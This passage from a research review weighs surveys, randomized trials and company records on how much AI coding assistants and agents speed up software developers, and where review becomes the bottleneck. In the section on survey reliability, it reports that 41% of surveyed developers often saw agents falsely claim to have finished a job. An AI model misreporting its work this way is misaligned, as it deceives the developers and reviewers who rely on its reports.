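For the Italian study, Calefato and colleagues interviewed 12 developers in the summer of 2024 at Apuliasoft, a software company in Bari with about 45 staff. All 12 used ChatGPT. One said that writing long, nested data files, a job the developer called very tedious, now took "one minute instead of seven hours". Others used it for routine jobs such as making test data or typing out a hundred similar lines. But nine of the twelve said that it struggled with complex tasks or ones that depended on the project's context. One would not use it for business logic, the rules particular to a client, such as who qualifies for a refund.

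The models behind those answers are now more than two years old. Calefato and colleagues surveyed 17 developers at the same company in February 2025, and none thought AI had slowed development, though three thought it had made the software slightly worse. They then surveyed 154 developers at small and medium-sized Italian firms between March and September 2025. People who believed the tools made them more productive were the most likely to plan to keep using them. The larger survey covered the tools in general, so the finding about routine coding comes from the interviews and from sessions in which a researcher went through developers' chat histories with them.

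Stack Overflow's much larger 2025 survey had similar results. Among agent users, 64% agreed that agents had helped them automate repetitive tasks, and 49% agreed that agents had helped them solve complex problems more effectively. When asked how well their AI tools handled complex tasks, 30% of all respondents chose one of the two favourable answers and 40% chose one of the two unfavourable ones.

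For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar, which sells software that checks code for faults, asked 1,149 developers how effective AI tools were for each task that they or their team had used them for.

| Task | Have used AI for it | Rate it very or extremely effective |
|---|---|---|
| Writing documentation | 74% | 74% |
| Explaining existing code | 78% | 66% |
| Starting projects made mostly of generated code | 48% | 62% |
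| Generating tests | 75% | 59% |
| Researching technical solutions | 74% | 59% |
| Translating code into another language | 50% | 58% |
| Helping to write new code | 90% | 55% |
| Reviewing code | 55% | 47% |
| Debugging | 65% | 44% |
| Refactoring | 72% | 43% |
| Adding to or changing existing code | 76% | 42% |

The tools score best on text about code and on new projects, and worst on the three tasks that involve changing existing code. About three-quarters of respondents had used AI to change existing code, so the low scores aren't due to people avoiding those tasks. The sum would also predict low scores there, as with the hypothetical change in a legacy codebase.

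An evaluation at the German industrial company Siemens seems to contradict the preference for routine work. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (Mersch, Johns and colleagues, 2026) describes how 500 volunteers used Claude Code on about 20 industrial software projects between November 2025 and March 2026. Siemens sent them a questionnaire six times, once every three weeks, and received 405 responses, an average of about 68 per round. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, we don't know how many people answered more than once.

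Of these respondents, 89% said the tool contributed moderately or significantly to their efficiency. The reported gains were about the same for routine and complex tasks, and for junior and senior engineers. Mersch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance varied consistently with task complexity in all three of their case studies, including Siemens. The Siemens answers on productivity do not support this. The conclusion better fits one of the other two cases, a two-week trial at the engineering firm EKS, in which developers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build prototypes in a language they did not know. The model produced mock-ups of user interfaces quickly, but it often failed or needed manual correction on detailed backend work, the part of a program that users don't see.

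The Siemens engineers were more positive about the tool's ability to read code than its ability to change it. Their feedback was 73% positive on how well it understood large codebases, 62% on the refactoring it suggested and 59% on how it carried the refactoring out. Sonar's respondents likewise rated AI tools higher for explaining existing code (66%) than for refactoring it (43%). An assistant may well handle a complex question about existing code better than a simple change to it, which would explain why dividing work into routine and complex gives inconsistent results.

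Mersch and colleagues put code-related tasks at 30% to 40% of total project time, so an agent that halved the time spent on all of them would save only 15% to 20% of total project time.

How much independence developers give agents seems to depend more on personal habit than on the type of task. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate that independence for 11 activities, on a scale from close supervision to the agent working alone. Testing (53%) and documentation (51%) most often got high independence, and planning (34%) least often. But some people supervised even test-writing closely, and others let agents plan alone. Consistent differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2%.

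The surveys disagree most about code quality. At Siemens, 73% of the feedback reported slight or significant improvements. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, only 38% of agent users agreed that agents had improved the quality of their code, and 30% disagreed. In a later survey by Wu and colleagues, when newer agents were in use, 65% of respondents reported bloated code. Different wording may explain some of the disagreement, since code can have fewer bugs and still be longer and harder to maintain. Respondents may also have been judging over different periods. The Siemens volunteers were at most five months into a company trial, while Wu and colleagues' respondents had used agents for a median of a year, which gives bloat more time to build up.

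### Who answers, and who asks

None of these surveys took a random sample of the world's programmers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which charts Stack Overflow's results, warns that the company promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to see it. Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI use in 2026, and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, which makes it harder to compare results between years.

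Some pollsters adjust for this. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), a public survey separate from the staff one, weighted its 24,534 responses by geography, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products. JetBrains still warns that its own users may have been more likely to respond. Weighting by known characteristics also can't correct for respondents' unmeasured enthusiasm for AI.

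These surveys largely leave out people who tried agents and gave up. Wu and colleagues accepted only current users, and Siemens asked only volunteers. Surveys that select more heavily for willing users tend to show the tools in a better light. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 69% of agent users agreed that agents had increased their productivity. In the two company surveys, 88% of agent evaluations at JetBrains and 89% of responses at Siemens reported a gain in productivity or efficiency. The company surveys are also more recent, so better models probably explain some of the difference.

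Some survey responses may not come from programmers. Wu and colleagues offered $6 for a valid response and received 583 submissions. They removed 251 because the respondents had finished implausibly fast, and more for duplication, failed attention checks and other faults. One rejected submission included an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it. Barely a third of the submissions remained, and the researchers admit that they may have discarded some honest answers and kept some false ones.

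Many surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers one that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, which uses AI to find the causes of bugs. The survey found that agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it, a result that favors Undo's business. Sonar also benefits if developers worry about generated code, while JetBrains, which sells AI coding tools, benefits if they don't. The results may still be true, and Wu and colleagues, who work at universities, also found that understanding unfamiliar code was the most tiring part of supervising agents. But the company that pays for a survey chooses the questions, the permitted answers and the headline. Stack Overflow, for instance, reports that 52% of developers saw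 a positive effect on their productivity. The question was whether AI tools had changed how they complete development work, so a programmer whose work had changed for the worse could have answered yes.

Survey respondents have the most trouble judging accurately how much time an assistant saved. Like the programmers who wrote first-hand accounts, most did each job only once and had to guess T. In the METR trial that Denicola took part in, developers thought that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The JetBrains estimates are also uncertain because, in 58% of evaluations, the agent had made possible some task in the past month that the engineer would otherwise have skipped, and there is no obvious way to calculate how many hours such a task saved. The middle half of the JetBrains estimates ran from 5 to 20 hours a week, probably because engineers counted differently as well as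 got different results.

Developers can answer questions about faults more easily than questions about time saved, because they only have to remember what the agent did, not imagine doing the job without it. They may still forget faults or remember the worst ones best, but the finding that 41% often saw agents falsely claim to have finished a job is better evidence of how agents fail than the median of 10 hours is of how much time agents save.

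## Experiments that timed programmers with and without AI

Bloggers and survey respondents mostly had to guess how AI affected the time their work took. Researchers can measure the effect by randomly choosing who works with the assistant, or which jobs people may use it for. With enough jobs, random assignment spreads the hard ones about evenly between the two groups, so any remaining difference in average time probably comes from the assistant. The first of these trials, in 2022, tested line completion, and the latest, in 2026, tested agents.

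### Early trials of Copilot

The best-known figure for how much time AI saves programmers is 55.8%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls it the most repeated productivity number in the literature it covers. The figure comes from a trial in May and June 2022, which Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. The researchers worked at Microsoft, MIT and GitHub, which sells Copilot.

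"The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity: Evidence from GitHub Copilot" describes an experiment with 95 freelance programmers, 45 of them picked at random to use Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. A real HTTP server waits for browsers to request web pages and sends the pages back. The toy version only had to take a request as text, return the right reply as text, and pass 12 tests that participants could see from the start. The pay ran from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, or 56% less. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a 21% saving to an 89% one. Participants underestimated the gain, guessing 35% on average.

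The task suited an AI assistant unusually well. The researchers had already specified what the program should do, which keeps p in the break-even sum small, and the tests did much of the checking, which keeps r small. Nobody had to fit the code into a larger project or maintain it. Peng and colleagues did not examine the code's quality.

Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer tested Copilot on ordinary work by giving some of their engineers access before everyone else. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works, the companies designed and ran these trials themselves, and the researchers analysed the data. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pools the results for 4,867 developers and reports that those using Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is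 roughly 6% to 46%, and the results varied between companies. Less experienced developers gained more, as they had in the HTTP server trial.

In these trials, a completed task is a pull request for whatever work the developer was doing, such as a new form, a bug fix or a change to a database. The pooled figure doesn't show which of these kinds of work Copilot helped with.

*Echoes of AI* summarises trials run by other companies. At Google, 96 engineers did the same realistic C++ task, and those with AI features took 21% less time, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for skill and familiarity with the task. At ANZ Bank, about 100 engineers solved short algorithmic problems in Python, and Copilot users took 42% less time. All of these trials tested completion or early chat tools, so they provide little evidence about agents.

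### METR's trial with experienced maintainers

The early trials are open to two objections. The HTTP server task is unlike most programming, and similar code probably appears often in the models' training data. Counting pull requests makes people who split the same work into smaller pieces appear to do more. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) raise both objections in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, and they designed METR's trial to avoid them.

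METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on projects they already knew. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real jobs from their project, each expected to take two hours or less, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that job. If they could, they were free to use any tool, or none. They sent the finished work through the project's normal review and reported how long the job had taken, including any changes the reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

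The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 of them with AI allowed. The AI-allowed jobs took 19% longer than the others (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This estimate adjusts for difficulty, because the AI-allowed jobs happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions. Without that adjustment, the gap would have been 34%.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts did no better, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists a saving of 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they could estimate the length of individual jobs fairly well. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without.

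The researchers also watched recordings of the developers' screens and labelled what they were doing, about ten seconds at a time. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for the model, reading its output and, to some extent, doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. Every developer reported having to modify generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

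On the jobs with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output. For a job that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes, so clean-up can't explain the whole 19-minute slowdown. Waiting for the AI took about 4%, or another 5 minutes. Much of the rest probably went on prompting and on attempts that developers threw away. One developer reported losing at least an hour on a job before undoing everything and writing the code by hand.

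Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, most of which fit the break-even sum. The developers knew their projects very well, which makes T small. The projects were large and complicated, and much of what a contributor needs to know was undocumented, so the models often edited the wrong place or removed a line that was there for a reason. The models were also unreliable, which adds correction rounds. One developer complained of "more to fix up, in terms of code conventions, code style".

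The fifth explanation is the developers' optimism. They were free to ignore the AI whenever it slowed them down, but they believed it was saving them a fifth of their time, so they had no reason to stop using it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which could make it worth using even when it is slower, though the researchers had too little evidence to say how much this mattered.

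The slowdown holds up fairly well against the obvious objections. The developers mostly used the best models of the time, and those who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. In 54 labelled recordings, the researchers found only three cases of forbidden AI use. The main limits are the sample of 16 people and the setting. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up even these developers.

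### The second trial and the jobs developers held back

METR began a larger trial with the latest tools in August 2025, when many open-source developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller or younger projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February.

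| Developers | Effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the newer estimates rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on speed. METR still thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that both estimates probably understate the speedup, because of how people responded when it asked them to take part.

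In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers in METR's trial said they had not submitted some jobs because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, because the trial might randomly assign them to be done without it. If a developer submits only jobs on which AI saves nothing and leaves out those on which it halves the time, the trial will measure no saving, however useful AI is in their normal work. Other developers refused to take part because they would not do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier.

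The jobs that did enter the trial were also harder to measure. Some developers were less likely to finish a job if they were assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those jobs. If the abandoned jobs were mostly slow ones, the finished ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who did something else while an agent ran often didn't know what time to report, and reporting the whole time until the agent finished would make AI look slower.

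METR's argument that its figures are a lower bound depends on developers knowing which of their jobs AI would speed up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, since its developers expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. TFD (2026), a blogger, tested the assumption on METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall, 12% faster on jobs where they had predicted it would save at least an hour, and 5% faster on the rest.

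The developers' predictions therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, and in the direction METR needs. The evidence is weak, though. TFD gives no confidence intervals, and it chose the one-hour cut-off partly because that produced a larger gap, since the aim was to see how big the effect of the missing jobs could be. For the same purpose, TFD calculated an overall figure of about 20% by assuming that half the jobs and half the developers were missing, that the missing jobs resembled the ones with high expectations, and that the missing developers gained as much as the developer with the largest speedup in the data, 25%. TFD stresses that this figure is not a best guess.

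If 20% is on the high side for late 2025, the developers who reported much larger savings may still have been overestimating them. It is also possible that developers held back many jobs like the one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. TFD's method would miss these, because it can only extrapolate from jobs that people were willing to submit.

### Extending code that an assistant helped to write

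Most of these trials time only the first programmer, so they miss any extra work for whoever changes the code next. *Echoes of AI*, by Borg and colleagues, tested for such extra work in an experiment that ran from October 2024 to January 2025, before agents were common. In the first phase, 76 programmers added a feature to a small Java web application, about half of them with an AI assistant, usually Copilot or ChatGPT. In the second phase, 75 new programmers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. About 95% of all participants were professionals.

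The people who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who extended hand-written code took 173. Times varied so much between people that the interval for this difference runs from 90 minutes faster with the AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the final code, as scored by a tool from CodeScene, where Borg works, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

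The experiment was too small to settle the question. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect, but only a third of those they invited submitted a working solution. About half of the participants across both phases took breaks, so the researchers had to rely on many participants' own estimates of how long they had worked. The results make it unlikely that AI-assisted code was drastically harder to extend, but the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

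Each solution also had to pass a set of tests before anyone received it, so the second programmers never worked with the worst output. Most of the extended solutions went to only one person, who changed them once. Duplicate code like the two sales-tax functions does no harm until the tax rate changes, so extending a small program once is a poor test for that kind of problem.

The median AI-assisted solution added 123 lines and the median hand-written one added 166, so the AI-assisted code does not generally look like the bloated code that survey respondents complain about. But four of the 39 AI-assisted solutions added more than 2,000 lines each, while the longest hand-written one added 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a library for styling web pages.

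The first phase also showed a time saving, a median of about 31%, but it was not randomised. Borg and colleagues let people who preferred working with AI do so, to stop them from cheating, and compared them with people who worked without it. The two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, the AI group had more Java beginners, which the researchers allowed for in their analysis.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial that tested an agent and also examined what happens when people extend code they prompted an AI to write. In the trial, 54 computer science students built a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half of the students, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code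 themselves. These students got weak assistance instead of no AI because the researchers thought that students told to use no AI might use it anyway. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from spring 2025.

The agent group finished the game faster and met more of its requirements, but did much worse when the students then had to answer questions about their own code. For the last task, everyone had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent group did only slightly better, despite starting from better code, and did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version.

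The students could give the agent the whole job with almost no effort because they had a written list of requirements, and about 79% of their prompts simply copied from it. Someone with a real project would often have to write that list first, so prompting would take longer and the saving would be smaller. This was a student exercise with a model that was already old when the study came out, but the loss of understanding is likely to matter in larger programs too, where it makes the next review harder.

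### Repetitive code compared with other work

Few of these experiments compare boilerplate with other code. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) summarizes an early study of Copilot that tried to. Programmers in the study wrote Dart code that creates, reads, updates and deletes records, a standard kind of boilerplate. Copilot cut the effort by about 70% on simple tasks and about 20% on more complex ones.

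*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, October 2026) reports the most detailed comparison with an agent, carried out at AKE Technologies, a small German company that programs industrial robots. The company does not let customers' code leave its own machines, so the researchers ran Claude Code on a local server with GPT-OSS 120B, a model that anyone can download but that is a good deal weaker than the ones Claude Code normally uses.

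Four engineers, each with at least seven years' experience, took part in the trial, which ran on two days eight weeks apart. One of them missed the second day. On the first day, each engineer did three kinds of task with the agent and three by hand, and on the second day they swapped which kinds they did with the agent. The team lead based the tasks on real projects, gave each a time limit of 30 to 60 minutes, and rated how well each solution worked from 1 to 5, where 3 means that it met expectations. The table combines the two days.

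| Task | Finished in time with the agent | Finished in time by hand | Mean rating with the agent | Mean rating by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and adapting existing routines | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Writing documentation | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Finding eight planted errors | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | not rated | not rated |
| Reversing a robot's path | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
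| Writing all the routes between a set of positions | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Stacking batteries | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Of these tasks, writing the routes is the closest to boilerplate. The engineers had to write a forward and a backward movement between every pair of positions on a list, or 30 routines for six positions. This was the only task where the agent's solutions worked at least as well as the hand-written ones on both days and followed the company's standards equally well.

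It's doubtful that the agent saved time even here. On the first day, the two engineers who used it took 20 and 38 minutes, and the two who worked by hand took 18 and 23. On the second day, one agent user took 15 minutes and the other reached the 45-minute limit, while the engineer working by hand took 15. Fares and Herbold note that the engineer who took 15 minutes with the agent had needed 18 by hand on the first day, but the difference is small and the engineer was doing this kind of task for the second time.

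Copying and adapting existing routines is also repetitive work, but everyone who did it by hand finished in 18 to 42 minutes, while everyone who used the agent hit the 60-minute limit without a working solution. The engineers had more to take into account in this task, because a list of positions is almost a complete specification, while a copied routine needs the right names everywhere and has to run at the right point in an existing program. This fits the preference for new code over changes to existing code in the Sonar survey, although with four engineers it could easily be a coincidence.

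The engineers made things worse by asking the agent to make every change, even adding or removing a comma. It often rewrote large parts of the code instead. As the conversations grew long, the agent moved away from correct versions. Its first answers were often a good start, but the repeated rewriting used up the time they had saved. Asking for a trivial change saves no time at best, and here it could also damage working code.

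The engineer with the most AI experience finished all three tasks by hand on the first day and only one of three with the agent. Yet this engineer agreed more strongly at the end of the day than at the start that the agent speeds up development. The tasks were different, so this is weaker evidence of a misjudgement than METR's.

METR's trials contain many more jobs, but METR did not sort them into boilerplate and other work. The closest comparison in the first trial is by familiarity. AI slowed developers down more on kinds of job they knew well, and on jobs they could do without looking anything up. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. But familiar work isn't the same as boilerplate, since a maintainer may know a subtle part of a project by heart and may never have written some very ordinary piece of code. One developer was setting up Git hooks, scripts that run automatically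 when someone saves a change, and estimated that this would have taken three hours more without AI. Such scripts are common, but this developer had never written one. If that is typical, AI saves the most time on code that is common in general but new to the programmer, and someone who has written a hundred similar forms would gain less than a newcomer.

TFD's reanalysis does not separate boilerplate either. An assistant can save an hour only on a job that takes more than an hour by hand, so the hypothetical 30-minute standard form would always fall in the group with low expectations, even if the assistant wrote it perfectly.

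A trial could separate the two kinds of work if developers labelled each job before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, just as METR's developers predicted how long each job would take. It would need far more than the 246 jobs in METR's first trial, which METR's researchers considered too few for firm conclusions about subgroups. Its organisers would also have to persuade developers to write boilerplate by hand half the time, and by 2026 that may be the work developers refuse to do without AI.

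## Company and project records of output after adopting AI

By late 2025, METR had trouble finding developers who would do half their work without AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by using existing records. GitHub logs the author, date and size of every pull request, and many AI tools log who used them and when, so researchers can compare developers' output before and after they adopted AI. But developers choose when to start using AI and how much to use it, rather than being randomly assigned, so anyone who starts during a busy month will seem more productive even if AI had no effect.

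### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The company paid for the tools and set no limits on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor at first and later mostly Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the last months of data reflect models less than a year older than those on sale in December 2026.

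The researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using AI. Other changes at the company could also have affected these numbers, so they adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI (up 30%), while those colleagues go from 20 to 22 (up 10%), the estimated effect of AI is 1.3 / 1.1, a gain of about 18%. Because developers started in different months, the researchers could separate the effect of starting to use AI from that of a single company-wide event, such as the email.

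This comparison is fair only if adopters would have changed as much as their colleagues did without AI. The two groups' output moved roughly in parallel before adoption. But some developers may have started using AI in the same month they decided to work differently, which would not be visible in the records.

The company reached its target only in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Output barely changed around the date of the email. It rose about 12% when a developer first used AI and roughly another 30% as that developer's use accumulated, for a total gain of 46% by April 2026.

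The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once, including people with no recorded AI use. AI may have caused some of it, for example through automated reviewers or tools that left no logs. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the average gain over all the months after adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. The two methods designed for staggered adoption gave 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

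The quarter of adopters who used AI most produced about three times as many pull requests as before, average users produced 5% to 26% more, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may be a result of high productivity as well as a cause. It was also expensive, with spending on Claude Code rising from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026 and spending per pull request rising more than tenfold. JetBrains engineers' token use also rose far faster than their commits.

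Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't appear to have responded to the public target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The number of files per pull request stayed the same, which means they were adding more lines to each file. Some of those lines may be the unnecessary code that survey respondents complained about.

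### Features, fixes and old code

He and colleagues used titles and branch names to sort the pull requests by kind, then estimated how much the number of each kind had grown for the same developers by April 2026. If AI helped only with boilerplate, routine pull requests should have grown fastest.

| Kind of pull request | Growth per developer |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 2.6 times |
| New features | 2.1 times |
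| Maintenance (dependency updates, tests, documentation, clean-up) | 1.9 times |
| All pull requests | 1.8 times |
| Reverts | 1.4 times |
| Unclassified | 1.2 times |

Maintenance includes tests and documentation, which developers in Sonar's survey rated among the better uses of AI tools. It still grew at about the same rate as other work, so the extra output was not mostly maintenance.

The sorting left a third of the pull requests uncategorized, and AI tools' work was easier to classify because they write more regular titles than people do. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or bugs in newly generated code. If many repaired newly generated code, some of the growth in output is rework.

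Microsoft's records show a similar shift towards larger work. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) covers 16,223 of the company's engineers from February to December 2025. It compares different weeks for the same engineer, holding constant the time spent in code editors and web browsers. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks they used Copilot most than in weeks they didn't use it. Most of the gain came with moderate use. The estimated gain was 21% in weeks with up to 41 prompts, suggestions and acceptances, 39% in weeks with 42 to 164, and barely higher above that.

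Pull requests that touched seven or more files rose by 70% in the heaviest weeks. When the researchers left out pull requests that changed only configuration or documentation, the gain at Microsoft rose to 58%. It would have fallen if engineers had simply switched to easy work.

Heilman and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, also tested other explanations for the result. If heavy Copilot weeks were just weeks when a whole team was rushing to meet a deadline, an engineer's Copilot use would also predict teammates' pull requests, but it hardly did (1% to 2%). Using the AI features in Word, Excel and similar programs also made almost no difference. The researchers acknowledge that they can't exclude the possibility that engineers use Copilot more in weeks when their tasks suit it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is on an average task.

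Together, the two studies are good evidence that AI helps with more than chores and trivial code. They are weaker evidence that it helps with more than boilerplate, meaning code that requires few decisions. A standard form, for example, is a new feature and can easily touch seven files, but much of it is boilerplate. Neither set of records shows how many decisions a pull request required, so a developer who had an agent write dozens of ordinary forms would look the same as one who had it design a payment system.

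The age of the code made a clearer difference. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. The older code includes a large Ruby core first written in 2012, while the newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go, so language may explain part of the gap. But the result fits both the hypothetical legacy change in the break-even calculation and METR's finding that early-2025 tools slowed maintainers on old projects.

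### From lines of code to releases

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at six stages, from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions of a program that its developers offer to users. They used public records and Microsoft's logs of Copilot use. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a developer who showed no sign of using AI in 2025 might have used it privately.

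The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The completion users started using Copilot in 2022, when it offered only completion. The agent users started in 2025 with Claude Code, Codex or Copilot's agents. Supervised agents work alongside the developer, and background agents work alone on a remote computer and open their own pull requests. For background agents, the figures are the agent's own output as a share of the developer's output before adoption.

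| Stage | Completion | Supervised agents | Background agents | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none possible | 30% |

The widely reported contrast between 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases comes from the last column. The 180% is the increase in commits, and it adds together gains by different groups of developers, some in 2022 and others in 2025, so no single group achieved it. It also averages individual percentages, so going from one commit a week to three counts as much as going from 20 to 60. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more.

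Demirer and colleagues explain the drop from stage to stage with what economists call weak links. Each stage needs output from the one before it and also human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. In their model, if one stage's output grows by a factor A, the next stage's output grows by the factor

(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3).

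Completion multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts a factor of 1.55 for files (measured 1.51), and repeating the calculation gives 1.30 for commits (1.36), 1.19 for pull requests (1.11), 1.13 for projects (1.14) and 1.09 for releases (1.10). The researchers chose the model's two parameters to match these same measurements, so the close fit is only limited support for the model. As A grows without limit, the formula's first term vanishes, so in the model even infinitely many lines of code would raise the number of files by at most 59%. The gain has a ceiling, as it does under Amdahl's law in the break-even sum, because people still have to do the later stages.

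Agents exceed that ceiling because they also help with later stages. Supervised agents raised the number of files by 187%, and background agents can open pull requests by themselves. The bottleneck may therefore keep moving towards release as tools improve.

Commits by early adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the better model. At the company with the doubling target, AI users did not gain more than non-users after any of three model releases, though this comparison was weak because only 36 developers had a month without AI after the last release. Gains there rose with how much people used AI. People also tend to use a model more when it gets better, so neither study can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of heavier use.

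The number of releases may also be an imperfect measure of value. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of new iPhone apps per month rose from at most 50,000 to about 100,000. But each month's new apps received no more ratings in total than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Some of the new apps are probably projects that nobody would have undertaken without AI, and many found hardly any users.

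*Who is using AI to code?*, published online in *Science* in January 2026, reports a far smaller gain. The study used a program that recognises AI-generated Python functions to analyse the work of 160,097 GitHub developers. It estimates that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this raised quarterly output by 3.6%. That increase is an average over developers who used AI a lot, a little or not at all, and the paper appeared too early to reflect that year's agents.

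### The work that moved to reviewers

At the company with the doubling target, the human bottleneck was code review. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had to handle about twice as many.

The company coped mainly by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

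The share of pull requests that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This pattern in the logs resembles the skimming that practitioners described to one another in the documents on code review.

Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size in the same month. They attracted about 9% more comments but no more rounds of review, so the delay does not seem to come from authors redoing the work. Pull requests that reviewers looked at closely also moved more slowly than before. The slowest tenth of those with a written comment took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with 63 hours before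 the tools spread. The company's overall delays fell in 2026 only because fewer pull requests were reviewed this closely.

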